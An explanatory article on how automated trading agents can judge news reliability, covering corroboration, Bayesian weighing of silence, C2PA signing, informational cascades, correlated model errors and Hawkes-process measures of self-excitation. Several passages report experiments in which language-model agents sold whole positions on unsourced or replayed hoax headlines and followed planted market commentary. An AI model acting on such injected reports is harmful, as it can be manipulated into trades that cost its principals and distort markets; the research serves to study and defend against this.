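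An authentic message can still be wrong. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US energy secretary Chris Wright posted that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day. The account was real and had not been hacked, but there had been no escort. Wright's department later blamed a wrongly captioned video. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the price of US crude oil fell by as much as 19%. Part of that fall probably came before the post, since Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) says oil prices extended earlier declines.

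The agent also needs corroboration, meaning confirmation by a source that did not get its information from the first one. Bloomberg initially based its report of the escort on Wright's post, so the report added no evidence. Jennifer Griffin of Fox News, citing her own military sources, reported that the claim was untrue, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*. An independent report usually cites a different witness or contains details that the first one lacks. Repeated wording suggests copying, and NBC News found identical or nearly identical language across the X accounts on 7 April. A program can easily detect repeated wording, but it will miss a copied story that a journalist has rewritten.

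Many events also leave physical or official traces. An explosion brings smoke, sirens and closed streets, and a change in tariffs needs an official text. A naval escort involves ships, and most large ships broadcast their position. But in March 2026, most of the oil still leaving the strait was on vessels that had switched off their transponders, Roytburg reports, so the lack of a signal would have been weak evidence against Wright's claim. An official statement earlier that day by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more useful. He had said the military was only starting to assess whether escorts were feasible, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz naval escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026).

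A price movement is not a trace of this kind, because the people trading may have seen only the same report.

### How much silence is worth

The last check is to ask who ought to know about the event and whether they have said anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to weigh their silence. Suppose a report of an explosion appears and the agent watches three news outlets for two minutes. The example makes four assumptions:

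- Before the agent hears from the outlets, the report is as likely to be true as false.
- If it is true, each outlet has a 60% chance of confirming it within two minutes.
- The outlets gather their news independently.
- No outlet confirms a false report.

If the explosion happened, the chance that all three outlets stay silent is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. If it did not happen, they are certain to stay silent. After two minutes of silence, the probability that the report is true is

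(0.5 × 0.064) / (0.5 × 0.064 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.06.

The agent's probability that the explosion happened has fallen from 50% to about 6%. Now suppose that all three outlets take their news from one feed, so that either all of them confirm the explosion or none does. The chance that all three are silent after a real explosion is then 0.4, so the agent's probability falls only to 29%.

| How the three outlets get their news | Chance that all are silent if the report is true | Probability that the report is true after their silence |
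|---|---|---|
| Each has its own reporters | 6.4% | 6% |
| Two share a feed, the third has its own reporters | 16% | 14% |
| All three share one feed | 40% | 29% |
| None has any way to find out | 100% | 50% |

The other assumptions matter as much. After ten seconds, each outlet might have only a 5% chance of having confirmed a true event, and silence from three independent outlets would lower the probability only from 50% to 46%. Some events are also harder to confirm. Many people would notice an explosion at the White House, but very few would know that a president was considering a change of policy. If each outlet had a 10% chance of confirming such a report, if true, within two minutes, silence from all three would leave the probability at 42%. The starting probability matters too. An agent that began 90% sure, perhaps because the report came from a source as reliable as AP, would still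 be 37% sure after silence that would lower a 50% probability to 6%.

Officials can also be slow to deny a false report. On 7 April 2025, the White House's first reported denial came 22 minutes after the first known post, so its silence at 10:15 was weak evidence for or against the report.

The fourth assumption failed that morning, when outlets repeated a false report. Suppose that an outlet has a 60% chance of carrying a true report and a 20% chance of carrying a false one. If one outlet carries a report, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to 75%. If three outlets carry it independently, the probability rises to 96%, but if two of them copied the first, it stays at 75%.

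### How language models respond to an unsourced headline

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested whether language models hold back from acting on a report that has no source. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in one company and had to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena wrote 108 market snapshots, covering three companies, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and positions that were either new or already losing money. Half included one headline, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. Each model answered every snapshot three times.

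Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. Every sale covered all or nearly all of the position. Luna never traded without a headline, so the headline alone accounts for its sales. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold on falling prices even without a headline, but with the headline they sold even when the price had just risen 6%.

Changing the news or the prompt made little difference. Wang and Saxena replaced the investigation with a cut in the company's profit forecast or the resignation of its chief executive. They also tried a more elaborate prompt, modelled on published trading systems, in which analysts summarise the market and a risk manager urges caution. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for every combination, and Luna in at least 20.

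Selling on such a report is not always a mistake, because the report might be true. The models also could not look for confirmation, so their only way to wait was to hold. None of the 108 snapshots contained the same headline with a named source, so the test does not measure how much the models discounted the headline for lacking one. But an agent that sells its whole position makes no allowance for the report being false, and one that does this on a single unsourced line is easy to manipulate.

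Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. In the oldest, from 2000, a forged press release about Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The others were the 2013 AP tweet, a fake 2022 tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. They replaced Barack Obama's name in the AP tweet with "the President" because Gemini often recognised the original from memory.

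| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | Sold in 100% of decisions | Sold in 100% | Sold in 100% |
| AP tweet | Held in 98% (AP and Pentagon together) | Sold in 99% | Sold in 96% |
| Pentagon report | Held in 98% (AP and Pentagon together) | Sold in 99% | Sold in 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | Sold in 0% | Sold in 25% | Sold in 97% |

Luna looks the most careful because it held and wrote that the item needed confirmation in 307 of its 324 answers on the two explosions, but it sold every time on the Emulex release. It may have treated an explosion as something other witnesses would report and a press release as the company's own word, though that explanation cannot be confirmed from this test. A model may ask for confirmation of one kind of news and not another, so a designer who wants every report checked has to build the check into the system.

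Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents based on language models and found none that both records where news came from and requires a second source before the agent trades.

### Why a trusted name is not enough

The simplest check compares the name or badge attached to a report with a list of trusted sources. Wang and Saxena argue that this check would probably have let all four hoaxes through. Hackers sent the AP tweet from AP's real account. The Emulex release reached investors through a genuine wire service, a company that distributes other companies' announcements. The Pentagon and Eli Lilly hoaxes came from fake accounts that Twitter (now X) had marked as verified. A stricter check that ignored badges and accepted only sources named on the list would have stopped those two, but not the AP tweet or the Emulex release.

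They recommend that agents record the origin of each item and require agreement from a majority of sources, or from a diverse set of them, before acting. A majority would have been a poor test on 7 April 2025, when CNBC, Reuters and Benzinga all reported the same false story. Requiring diverse sources is better, provided that the reports come from different witnesses and not just different publishers.

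Cryptography can make the name on a report much harder to fake. The most prominent standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When a publisher creates a photograph, video or document, its software attaches a record of the file's origin and edits. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret key. A reader's software recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since the publisher signed it.

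C2PA states that these records cannot show whether the content is true. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, but its *Media Provenance* warns that this verification cannot show whether what they publish is true. The system can also fail. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon cancelled every certificate it had issued after a photographer found a way to get valid signatures on images that should not have had them.

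Signing would have helped most in the 2013 AP hack. A hacker with the password to AP's Twitter account, but without AP's signing key, could have posted only an unsigned message, and an agent that knew AP signed everything would have noticed the missing signature. Signing would also expose an impostor who opens an account in Eli Lilly's name. It would not have stopped the Emulex release, because the wire service would have signed the forgery like everything else it sent. It also would not have stopped Reuters's tariff story or Wright's tanker post, because both could have carried valid signatures.

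Paid news feeds can also carry false reports. A secure connection to a publisher guarantees only that nobody changed the message on the way. The false tariff headline also reached traders through Bloomberg's own software.

Signing is optional and most news is unsigned, so an agent cannot yet generally treat a missing signature as a warning sign. IPTC names the BBC, Canada's CBC, Agence France-Presse and two German broadcasters among the publishers with certificates on its list. If signing spreads, it could also help with corroboration. A C2PA record can list the earlier files used to make a new one, so if a Reuters story listed a CNBC broadcast as its source, an agent could see that the two reports were not independent. This depends on publishers filling in the record honestly and completely.

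### What waiting costs when the report is true

Every check takes time, and if the report is true, the price moves while the agent is checking. Suppose that a report would raise a share's value if true and leave it unchanged if false. The price has risen by *a* percent when the agent reads the report, and it will have risen by *c* percent by the time someone confirms a true one. If the report is true, an agent that buys at once pays *c* − *a* less than one that waits. If it is false, the agent that bought loses *a* when the price falls back. With *p* as the probability that the report is true, and ignoring trading costs, buying at once pays on average if

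*p*(*c* − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*a*, which simplifies to *p* > *a*/*c*.

When *c* is 6%, an agent that reads the report after the price has risen 1% should buy if the report has more than a 17% chance of being true. If the price has already risen 5%, that threshold is 83%. A fast trader can therefore profit on average by acting on reports that are probably false, which helps explain how a headline can move a market when few people fully believe it. Someone who arrives late should check more carefully because the price has risen, rather than less carefully, as Walter Bloomberg's owners did. The formula includes only the agent's own profit and leaves out what its purchase costs the people who buy after it.

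On 9 April, two days after the false headline, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. According to KTVU's *Stocks soar as Trump announces 90-day tariff pause*, the S&P 500 had been down that morning but rose as soon as he posted the news and was soon up 7.8%. ABC News' *The Latest* (2025) reports that it closed up 9.5%. An agent that waited to buy until the index was up 7.8% would have made only about 1.6% by the close. An agent that had marked the whole idea of a pause as false on Monday might have waited even longer. Monday's denial was evidence about what Hassett had said and what the White House was then prepared to announce, but it was much weaker evidence about what Trump would do on Wednesday.

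A careful agent could still have acted quickly on 9 April. The announcement came from the person who could order the pause, so once the agent had confirmed that the account was Trump's and had not been hacked, a second news outlet could have added little. Wright's post was different because it described something the Navy had supposedly already done, and an energy secretary can be wrong about that.

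The agent has to distinguish a decision from a remark. On 9 March 2026, Trump told CBS that the war with Iran was "very complete, pretty much", and crude oil fell by nearly $34 a barrel within hours, Roytburg reports. The next day the defence secretary promised the most intense strikes so far.

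## Working out how many independent observations lie behind an agreement

An agent can sometimes trace copying among news outlets because they publish their words, but a trade comes with no explanation. Suppose ten automated agents sell the drug company's shares within a minute. If each has separately learned something about the regulator's decision, the ten sales are strong evidence of a real event. If nine copied the first, or if all ten run on the same model and read the same feed, the sales are hardly better evidence than a single sale. An agent that treats them as ten observations in that case is double counting, or using the same information more than once as if it were new each time.

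### How sensible agents end up copying one another

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. At first, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B and can infer that the first had a tip for A. These two tips cancel out, so the second person relies on the starting odds and also goes to A.

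The second person would have gone to A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better. Each person has chosen sensibly, but anyone who follows the crowd withholds a tip that later people could have used. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality. It can be so large that people would all agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

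Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade is a kind of reaction cascade in which an agent does best to copy those before it, whatever its own information suggests.

Their model applies easily to the drug company. The regulator has either approved or rejected the drug, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Agents decide in turn whether to buy or sell. Each has a private signal, such as its own reading of the trial data, that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier agents did but not their signals.

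The first agent follows its signal, so if it sells, everyone can infer that its signal was bad. If the second agent also has a bad signal, it sells too. If it has a good one, the two signals cancel out, and in the model it tosses a coin. A second sale therefore usually reflects a second bad signal but sometimes only a coin toss, and it raises the probability that selling is correct from 70% to about 75%.

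The third agent starts from that 75%. A good signal of its own would lower the probability to 57%, which is above half, so it would still sell. It would also sell after a bad signal, so its sale adds no information, and the fourth agent faces the same choice with the same evidence.

| Sales in a row | Probability of rejection if agents saw earlier sales | Probability of rejection if each decided alone |
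|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 10 | 75% | 99.98% |

When each agent's signal is right 70% of the time, there is a 79% chance that a cascade of buying or selling has begun after two decisions. About a quarter of cascades go the wrong way, so a crowd of any size does only slightly better than a single agent relying on its own signal, which would be wrong 30% of the time. If the agents could see one another's signals, later agents would almost always reach the right answer.

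Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that such cascades are fragile. After a hundred sales, the probability of rejection is only 75%. One public report that the regulator approved the drug, no more reliable than any agent's private signal, would lower it to 57%, and the next agent with a good signal would then buy. If the agents had made a hundred separate discoveries, such a weak report would not have stopped the selling. A long run of selling that stops after minor news therefore probably had little information behind it.

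The model keeps the cost of acting fixed, whereas in a market each sale lowers the price. If the price quickly reflects the information in those sales, an agent with a favorable signal will find the shares cheap and buy them, which ends the run of sales. The model fits better when prices adjust slowly or when agents are choosing something that has no price, such as which report to believe.

An agent watching ten sales should ask which sellers could have seen the others sell. Sales made too early to be reactions to the first one count for more than later sales. This check rules out copying, but agents that never see one another can still make the same mistake.

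Copying may not be the main reason language models agree. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, simulated a year of trading with 32 agents on each of four models. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on company accounts and trading on price patterns, and half the agents were told to lean towards whatever the majority did. This instruction had a statistically significant effect in only one model, and chance alone would produce a result that strong in at least one of four models about 15% of the time. With 16 agents in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect, so the result is weak evidence that the agents resist copying.

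### The effective number of independent sources

Suppose *N* agents each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors all have the same variance, which is the average squared error when the estimates are not biased up or down. The errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance by *N*. When they are correlated, the average has a variance of

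(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

times that of a single estimate. The effective number of independent sources is the number of fully independent agents whose average would be equally accurate:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. If *r* is 0.4, no number of agents can be worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | Any number of agents |
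|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | At most 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | At most 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | At most 1.4 |

Decision theorists knew of such limits long before language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the example of ten similar human experts who provide as much information as two or three independent ones. The formula gives this result when the correlation between the experts is only about 0.26 to 0.44.

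The effect on an agent's beliefs can be large. Suppose ten agents warn that the regulator has rejected the drug, each warning is right 70% of the time, and rejection and approval were equally likely beforehand. If the warnings are independent, the probability of rejection is 99.98%. If they are worth 1.4 independent warnings, it is about 77%. (The second figure is approximate, because the formula describes averages of estimates and not yes-or-no answers.)

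Whether agents count as independent observers depends on whether they are wrong on the same occasions, not on how often they agree. Agents that are always right also always agree, and their agreement is excellent evidence. An agent can learn whether others share errors only from past cases in which the truth later came out. Those cases should resemble the present one, because agents that make unrelated mistakes on quiet days may all misread the same alarming headline.

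The formula also assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated. Suppose nine agents are exact copies and the tenth is independent. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.8, so the formula gives 1.2 effective sources. That is correct for a simple average, in which the nine copies outweigh the tenth agent. An agent that recognised the copies and counted them as one would have two independent sources. Grouping similar agents before averaging can therefore recover information that a simple average loses.

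### Ten forecasters worth about 1.4

Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, covering "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". By then, researchers had begun to measure how much language models' errors overlap.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on 50 questions per trial, each with one right and one wrong answer. The agents started with $100 each and traded in turn for three rounds, seeing the current price before each bet. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. Given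 the margins of error, the market was about as accurate as a single agent.

Adding agents did not improve accuracy, which stayed between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. The effective number of independent observations stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

The agents could see the price, so some of their agreement might have come from copying. But copies of Llama that answered alone, outside the market, had a correlation of 0.59, against 0.60 to 0.70 in the markets. Most of the correlation must therefore have come from what the copies had in common. The correlation between models from four families, each by a different developer, averaged 0.40. Ten agents with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

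Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or an automated grader preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, a family of openly released models, from before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, but the higher correlation made each additional copy less useful.

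The exact figures may not carry over to trading. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and models that learned the same misconceptions will fail together. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. The correlation of 0.7 shows how strongly copies of a model can fail together, but an agent should not assume that value for the traders it is watching.

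### A crowd of any size worth about two models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied trading decisions directly by dividing each agent's order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the price and fundamental value. If the price is $100 and the agent has information that the asset is worth $120, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The non-corrective part is everything else, including responses to recent trends, analysts' opinions and limits on the agent's cash.

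Non-corrective trading need not be unreasonable. If it is independent across agents, one agent's extra buying tends to offset another's extra selling. If it is correlated, it pushes the price in one direction. With *σ*² as the variance of one agent's non-corrective part, the average across *N* agents has a variance of

(1 − *r*)*σ*² / *N* + *rσ*².

Only the first term shrinks as agents join, so the total can never fall below the second term. This is the same limit as 1/*r* in another form.

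Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders across models. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could reduce it only to 0.010. The correlation between models was therefore nearly 0.5, so even a very large crowd was worth only about two independent models. They checked this with random groups of two to eight, so the claim about larger crowds rests on the formula.

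Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness in each model's behaviour, so agents acting on a single answer would probably be somewhat less correlated, but the shared part of their behaviour would be just as large.

More capable models behaved more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability by ratings in Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, and by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A pair's average capability and whether its two models came from the same company together accounted for 47% of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by Arena ratings, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro scores. Both relationships were statistically significant. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and the regression appears to have treated the pairs as independent. If so, it involved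 a version of the double counting that the researchers themselves warn about, and the evidence is weaker than the significance levels suggest. Most of the models were also small and cheap, so any conclusion about the strongest current models is an extrapolation.

Ross and colleagues found that models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Few of their pairs shared a company, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their result is compatible with that of Begin and colleagues, who compared copies of one model with different models, because Ross and colleagues compared only different models. Using several models instead of copies of one probably helps, but models from different companies are not necessarily independent.

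### When agreement helps and when it does harm

Correlated agents do not always harm a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, a market maker, language-model agents, and noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each agent saw the price, its own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. All the language-model agents in a run used the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model. The researchers ran each set-up five times with different random numbers.

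The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most strongly on any gap it detected. The agents' agreement did no harm here because their shared estimate was nearly right.

Then every agent received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were general and pointed in different directions, and the agents still tracked the true value better than noise traders alone. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. In that version, the price moved further from the true value as more language models joined. With no noise traders left, the average gap was five to seven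 times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

The models often sold just after the asset had become more valuable. 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% under the mixed commentary. Anyone who treated their sales as independent evidence of bad news would have counted the same false commentary many times.

This experiment shows clearly how a shared input can turn useful agreement into a shared error, but its numbers should not be applied to real markets. Ross and colleagues ran each version of the commentary test only three times. The market had one asset, a simple rule for moving the price, and a true value that trading could not affect. The commentary also told the agents what to do, so the test partly measures how readily they follow instructions. The experiment does not show that more capable models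 make a market less stable, because it compared only three models and did not vary capability separately. That conclusion depends on combining the simulated market's results with the earlier finding that capable models act more alike.

### Combining estimates without counting anything twice

Engineers who build sensor networks have dealt with double counting for decades. A car may estimate a pedestrian's position and send the estimate to a second car, which combines it with its own measurements and broadcasts the result. If the first car treats that broadcast as independent evidence, it counts its own measurement twice. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, point out that keeping track of which sensor measured what quickly becomes impossible in a large network.

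Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection for this situation in 1997. It combines estimates safely even when nobody knows how their errors are related. Suppose two estimates of the same quantity have error variances *P*₁ and *P*₂. If their errors are independent, the variance *P* of the best combination follows from

1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂.

Covariance intersection uses

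1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses to make *P* as small as possible. The two weights add up to 1, so a second copy of the same estimate cannot make the result look more certain.

Suppose an agent estimates that a share is worth $96, with a variance of 4, so its typical error is $2. It publishes the estimate, and other agents repeat it nine times. If the agent treats the repetitions as independent and averages them with its own estimate, it calculates a variance of 0.4 and a typical error of about 63 cents, though it has learned nothing. If it combines them by covariance intersection instead, the variance stays at 4.

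Covariance intersection is just as cautious when the second estimate contains new information. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Assuming independence gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If the variances are 1 and 4, assuming independence gives 0.8, but covariance intersection keeps the better estimate and discards the other.

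Covariance intersection is more useful when the sources know different things. Suppose two agents each estimate how much of a fall in a company's share price its own news justifies and how much the state of the whole market justifies. The first agent's errors have a variance of 1 for the company and 4 for the market, and the second agent's have 4 and 1. Assume that each agent's two errors are uncorrelated, but that nobody knows how one agent's errors are correlated with the other's. Each agent's estimate of the total then has a variance of 5. Combining the first agent's estimate for the company with the second's for the market could leave a variance as high as 4. Covariance intersection with equal weights guarantees a variance of at most 3.2. Assuming that the two agents' errors are independent would give 1.6, which may be far too low.

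*State Estimation* (2026) notes that the method behind this guarantee produces pessimistic results because it cannot use any independent information in the sources. An agent that treated every agreement this way would give ten separate discoveries no more weight than one, and would react too slowly to many real events.

Records of where information came from allow a better compromise. The patent application *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2003) describes dividing an estimate's error into a part known to be independent and a remainder that may be shared. Suppose two agents' estimates each have a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from a news feed that both read and 3 from their separate research. Averaging the estimates halves the independent part but not the shared part, so the combined variance is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.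 Full independence would give 2, and covariance intersection would give 4. A trading agent could divide the error this way if it knew which feeds and models the other agents used, though it would often have to guess the size of each part. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes partial knowledge as an active area of research, whereas methods for complete ignorance are mature.

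*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that machines share what is new in their latest measurements, where possible, instead of their full conclusions. A trading agent would therefore ask another agent what it has observed since its last message. The reply "I have read the regulator's notice" is useful evidence, but "I am 90% sure the drug has failed" may only repeat the trading agent's own opinion. The textbook also advises engineers to keep comparing actual errors with predicted ones. If an agent's estimates miss by more than $2 much more often than it predicted, it has probably overlooked a correlation or trusted a source too much.

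Such checks matter because covariance intersection protects only against unknown correlation and still requires that no source understate its own uncertainty. The agents that Begin and colleagues tested usually reported 90–100% confidence but were right only about 70% of the time. An agent that used those figures unchanged would be overconfident even if it counted every source only once, so it should first adjust each source's stated confidence to match its past accuracy.

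## Reading the timing of activity for signs of self-excitation

If agents are mostly responding to one another, their trades should arrive in bursts, because each trade makes others more likely for a while. An agent can look for this pattern using only the times of the trades, without knowing who traded or what they had read.

Statisticians describe such bursts with the Hawkes process. Alan Hawkes introduced it in the early 1970s, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015) reviews its many uses in markets.

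### How each event raises the rate of the next

In studies of trading, an event is often a change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best bid and the best offer. The model gives the rate at which events arrive at time *t*:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + *φ*(*t* − *t*₁) + *φ*(*t* − *t*₂) + …

The background rate *μ* covers events with outside causes. The times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are those of all earlier events, and the function *φ*, called the kernel, gives the amount that each one still adds to the rate. A common choice is the exponential kernel,

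*φ*(*s*) = *nβ* exp(−*βs*),

where *s* is the time since the event and *β* sets how quickly its influence fades.

Suppose *μ* is 0.1 per second, so outside causes change the mid-price once every ten seconds on average. Let *n* be 0.72 and *β* be 0.5. Each change immediately raises the rate by 0.36. This increase shrinks to 0.13 after two seconds and to almost nothing after ten. Adding it up over all later times gives 0.36/0.5, or 0.72, which is the branching ratio *n*, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

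Triggered events trigger others in turn, on average *n*² at the second step and *n*³ at the third, so they add up like the falls in price in the earlier formula *x*/(1 − *g*). Including the outside event itself, the total is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *n*).

The average total is about 3.6 events at *n* = 0.72 and 20 at *n* = 0.95. Of the 3.6 events, 2.6 are triggered, or 72%. If the background rate is steady, *n* is therefore also the share of all events that are reactions. At *n* = 1 the average total has no limit, and above 1 a single event can set off an endless chain.

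*n* counts events, whereas *g* compares percentages of price. In the simplest version of the model, a tiny rise counts as much as a large fall. An *n* of 0.95 therefore does not mean that reactions caused 95% of a loss.

Researchers usually estimate *μ*, *n* and *β* by choosing the values that make the observed times most probable. Good values give a high rate when events occurred and a low rate in the gaps between them.

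### The falls of 27 April and 6 May 2010

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to the E-mini, the futures contract that led the 2010 flash crash. Their data ran from January 1998 to August 2010 and contained 24.3 million mid-price changes in regular trading hours. They used windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, moved forward five minutes at a time, and treated *μ*, *n* and *β* as constant within each window. Their estimates of *n* were around 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007.

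They then compared two days with similar falls in price and similarly heavy trading. On 27 April 2010, the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greece's debt rating to BB+ and lowered Portugal's, and *n* stayed within its usual range. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, *n* rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at 2:45 p.m. If these estimates are right, each outside event was setting off a chain of about 20 price changes instead of 3.6. An agent that followed only price and volume would have seen little difference between the two days.

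Filimonov and Sornette suggest that *n* could also give early warning. At about 2:30, *n* was already above its 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of readings exceed, although trading was speeding up no faster than it had on 27 April. Waddell & Reed began its large sale at 2:32, so a genuine signal at 2:30 would have reflected the market's fragility before the sale. But an agent that takes a reading every five minutes will get about four readings a day above that level in ordinary conditions. Two days, chosen because people already knew how they differed, are not enough to show how often such a warning would be false.

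Some of the triggered events may also come from one agent continuing its own activity rather than reacting to another agent. When a program sells in small pieces, as Waddell & Reed's did, each piece tends to follow the last, so one decision can look like a long chain of reactions. Filimonov and Sornette list order splitting alongside herding as a source of self-excitation.

### When outside causes come faster

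The model treats any clustering that a constant background rate cannot explain as self-excitation. Suppose traders never react to one another, but a news story makes them all busier. The mid-price changes an average of 60 times a minute for five minutes, then an average of 120 times a minute for the next five. The events are independent throughout, so the true *n* is 0.

A formula in Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, leads to a quick estimate. In a Hawkes process, the variance of the number of events in a long enough interval is 1/(1 − *n*)² times the mean. In the example, the mean is 90 events a minute. The variance is 990, of which 90 comes from chance and 900 from the change in the rate. The variance is therefore 11 times the mean, and the estimate is

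*n* = 1 − 1/√11 ≈ 0.70.

A doubling of outside activity alone has produced about the same *n* as Filimonov and Sornette found on a normal day. Their method is more refined but shares this weakness, as they later showed in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). They simulated independent events whose rate changed from time to time, and the fitted *n* was close to 1 even though the true *n* was 0.

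This weakens the comparison between April and May. At the height of the flash crash, the mid-price changed as many as 194 times in one second, compared with an average of 1.5 times a second in 2008. Fitting a constant background rate to minutes when activity was increasing sharply could account for part of the rise to 0.95. Self-excitation also makes activity increase sharply, so the rise is still evidence of a reaction cascade, but a news shock that made traders much busier could have raised *n* too.

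In 2012 Filimonov and Sornette tested whether *n* tracks how busy a market is. They scattered each day's price changes at random across the day, and the estimates dropped well below the real ones, so a large number of events alone does not raise *n*. But the scattering also removed every sudden change in the rate, so the test could not detect the problem they described a year later.

The model's fit to the data is also weaker than its 0.12% failure rate in ten-minute windows suggests. Because the timestamps were rounded to the second, the researchers placed the events within each second at random, 50 times over, and counted a window as a failure only if all 50 versions failed the test. When they lengthened the windows to an hour, more than half failed.

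### How far back the kernel reaches

An exponential kernel has a single time scale, beyond which an event has practically no influence. Hardiman and colleagues instead used a power-law kernel, in which an event's influence fades roughly as 1/*s*^1.15, falling quickly at first but leaving a long tail. They fitted it to the same contract from 1998 to 2011, in two-month periods, and found that *n* stayed close to 1 throughout.

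The kernel's tail explains much of the disagreement. The share of an event's influence that comes more than half an hour later is about (*s*₀/1,800)^0.15, where *s*₀ is the time in seconds that the fastest reactions take. That share is 32% if *s*₀ is one second and 12% if it is one millisecond. As trading programs became faster, short windows would therefore have captured more of the reactions even if the total had not changed.

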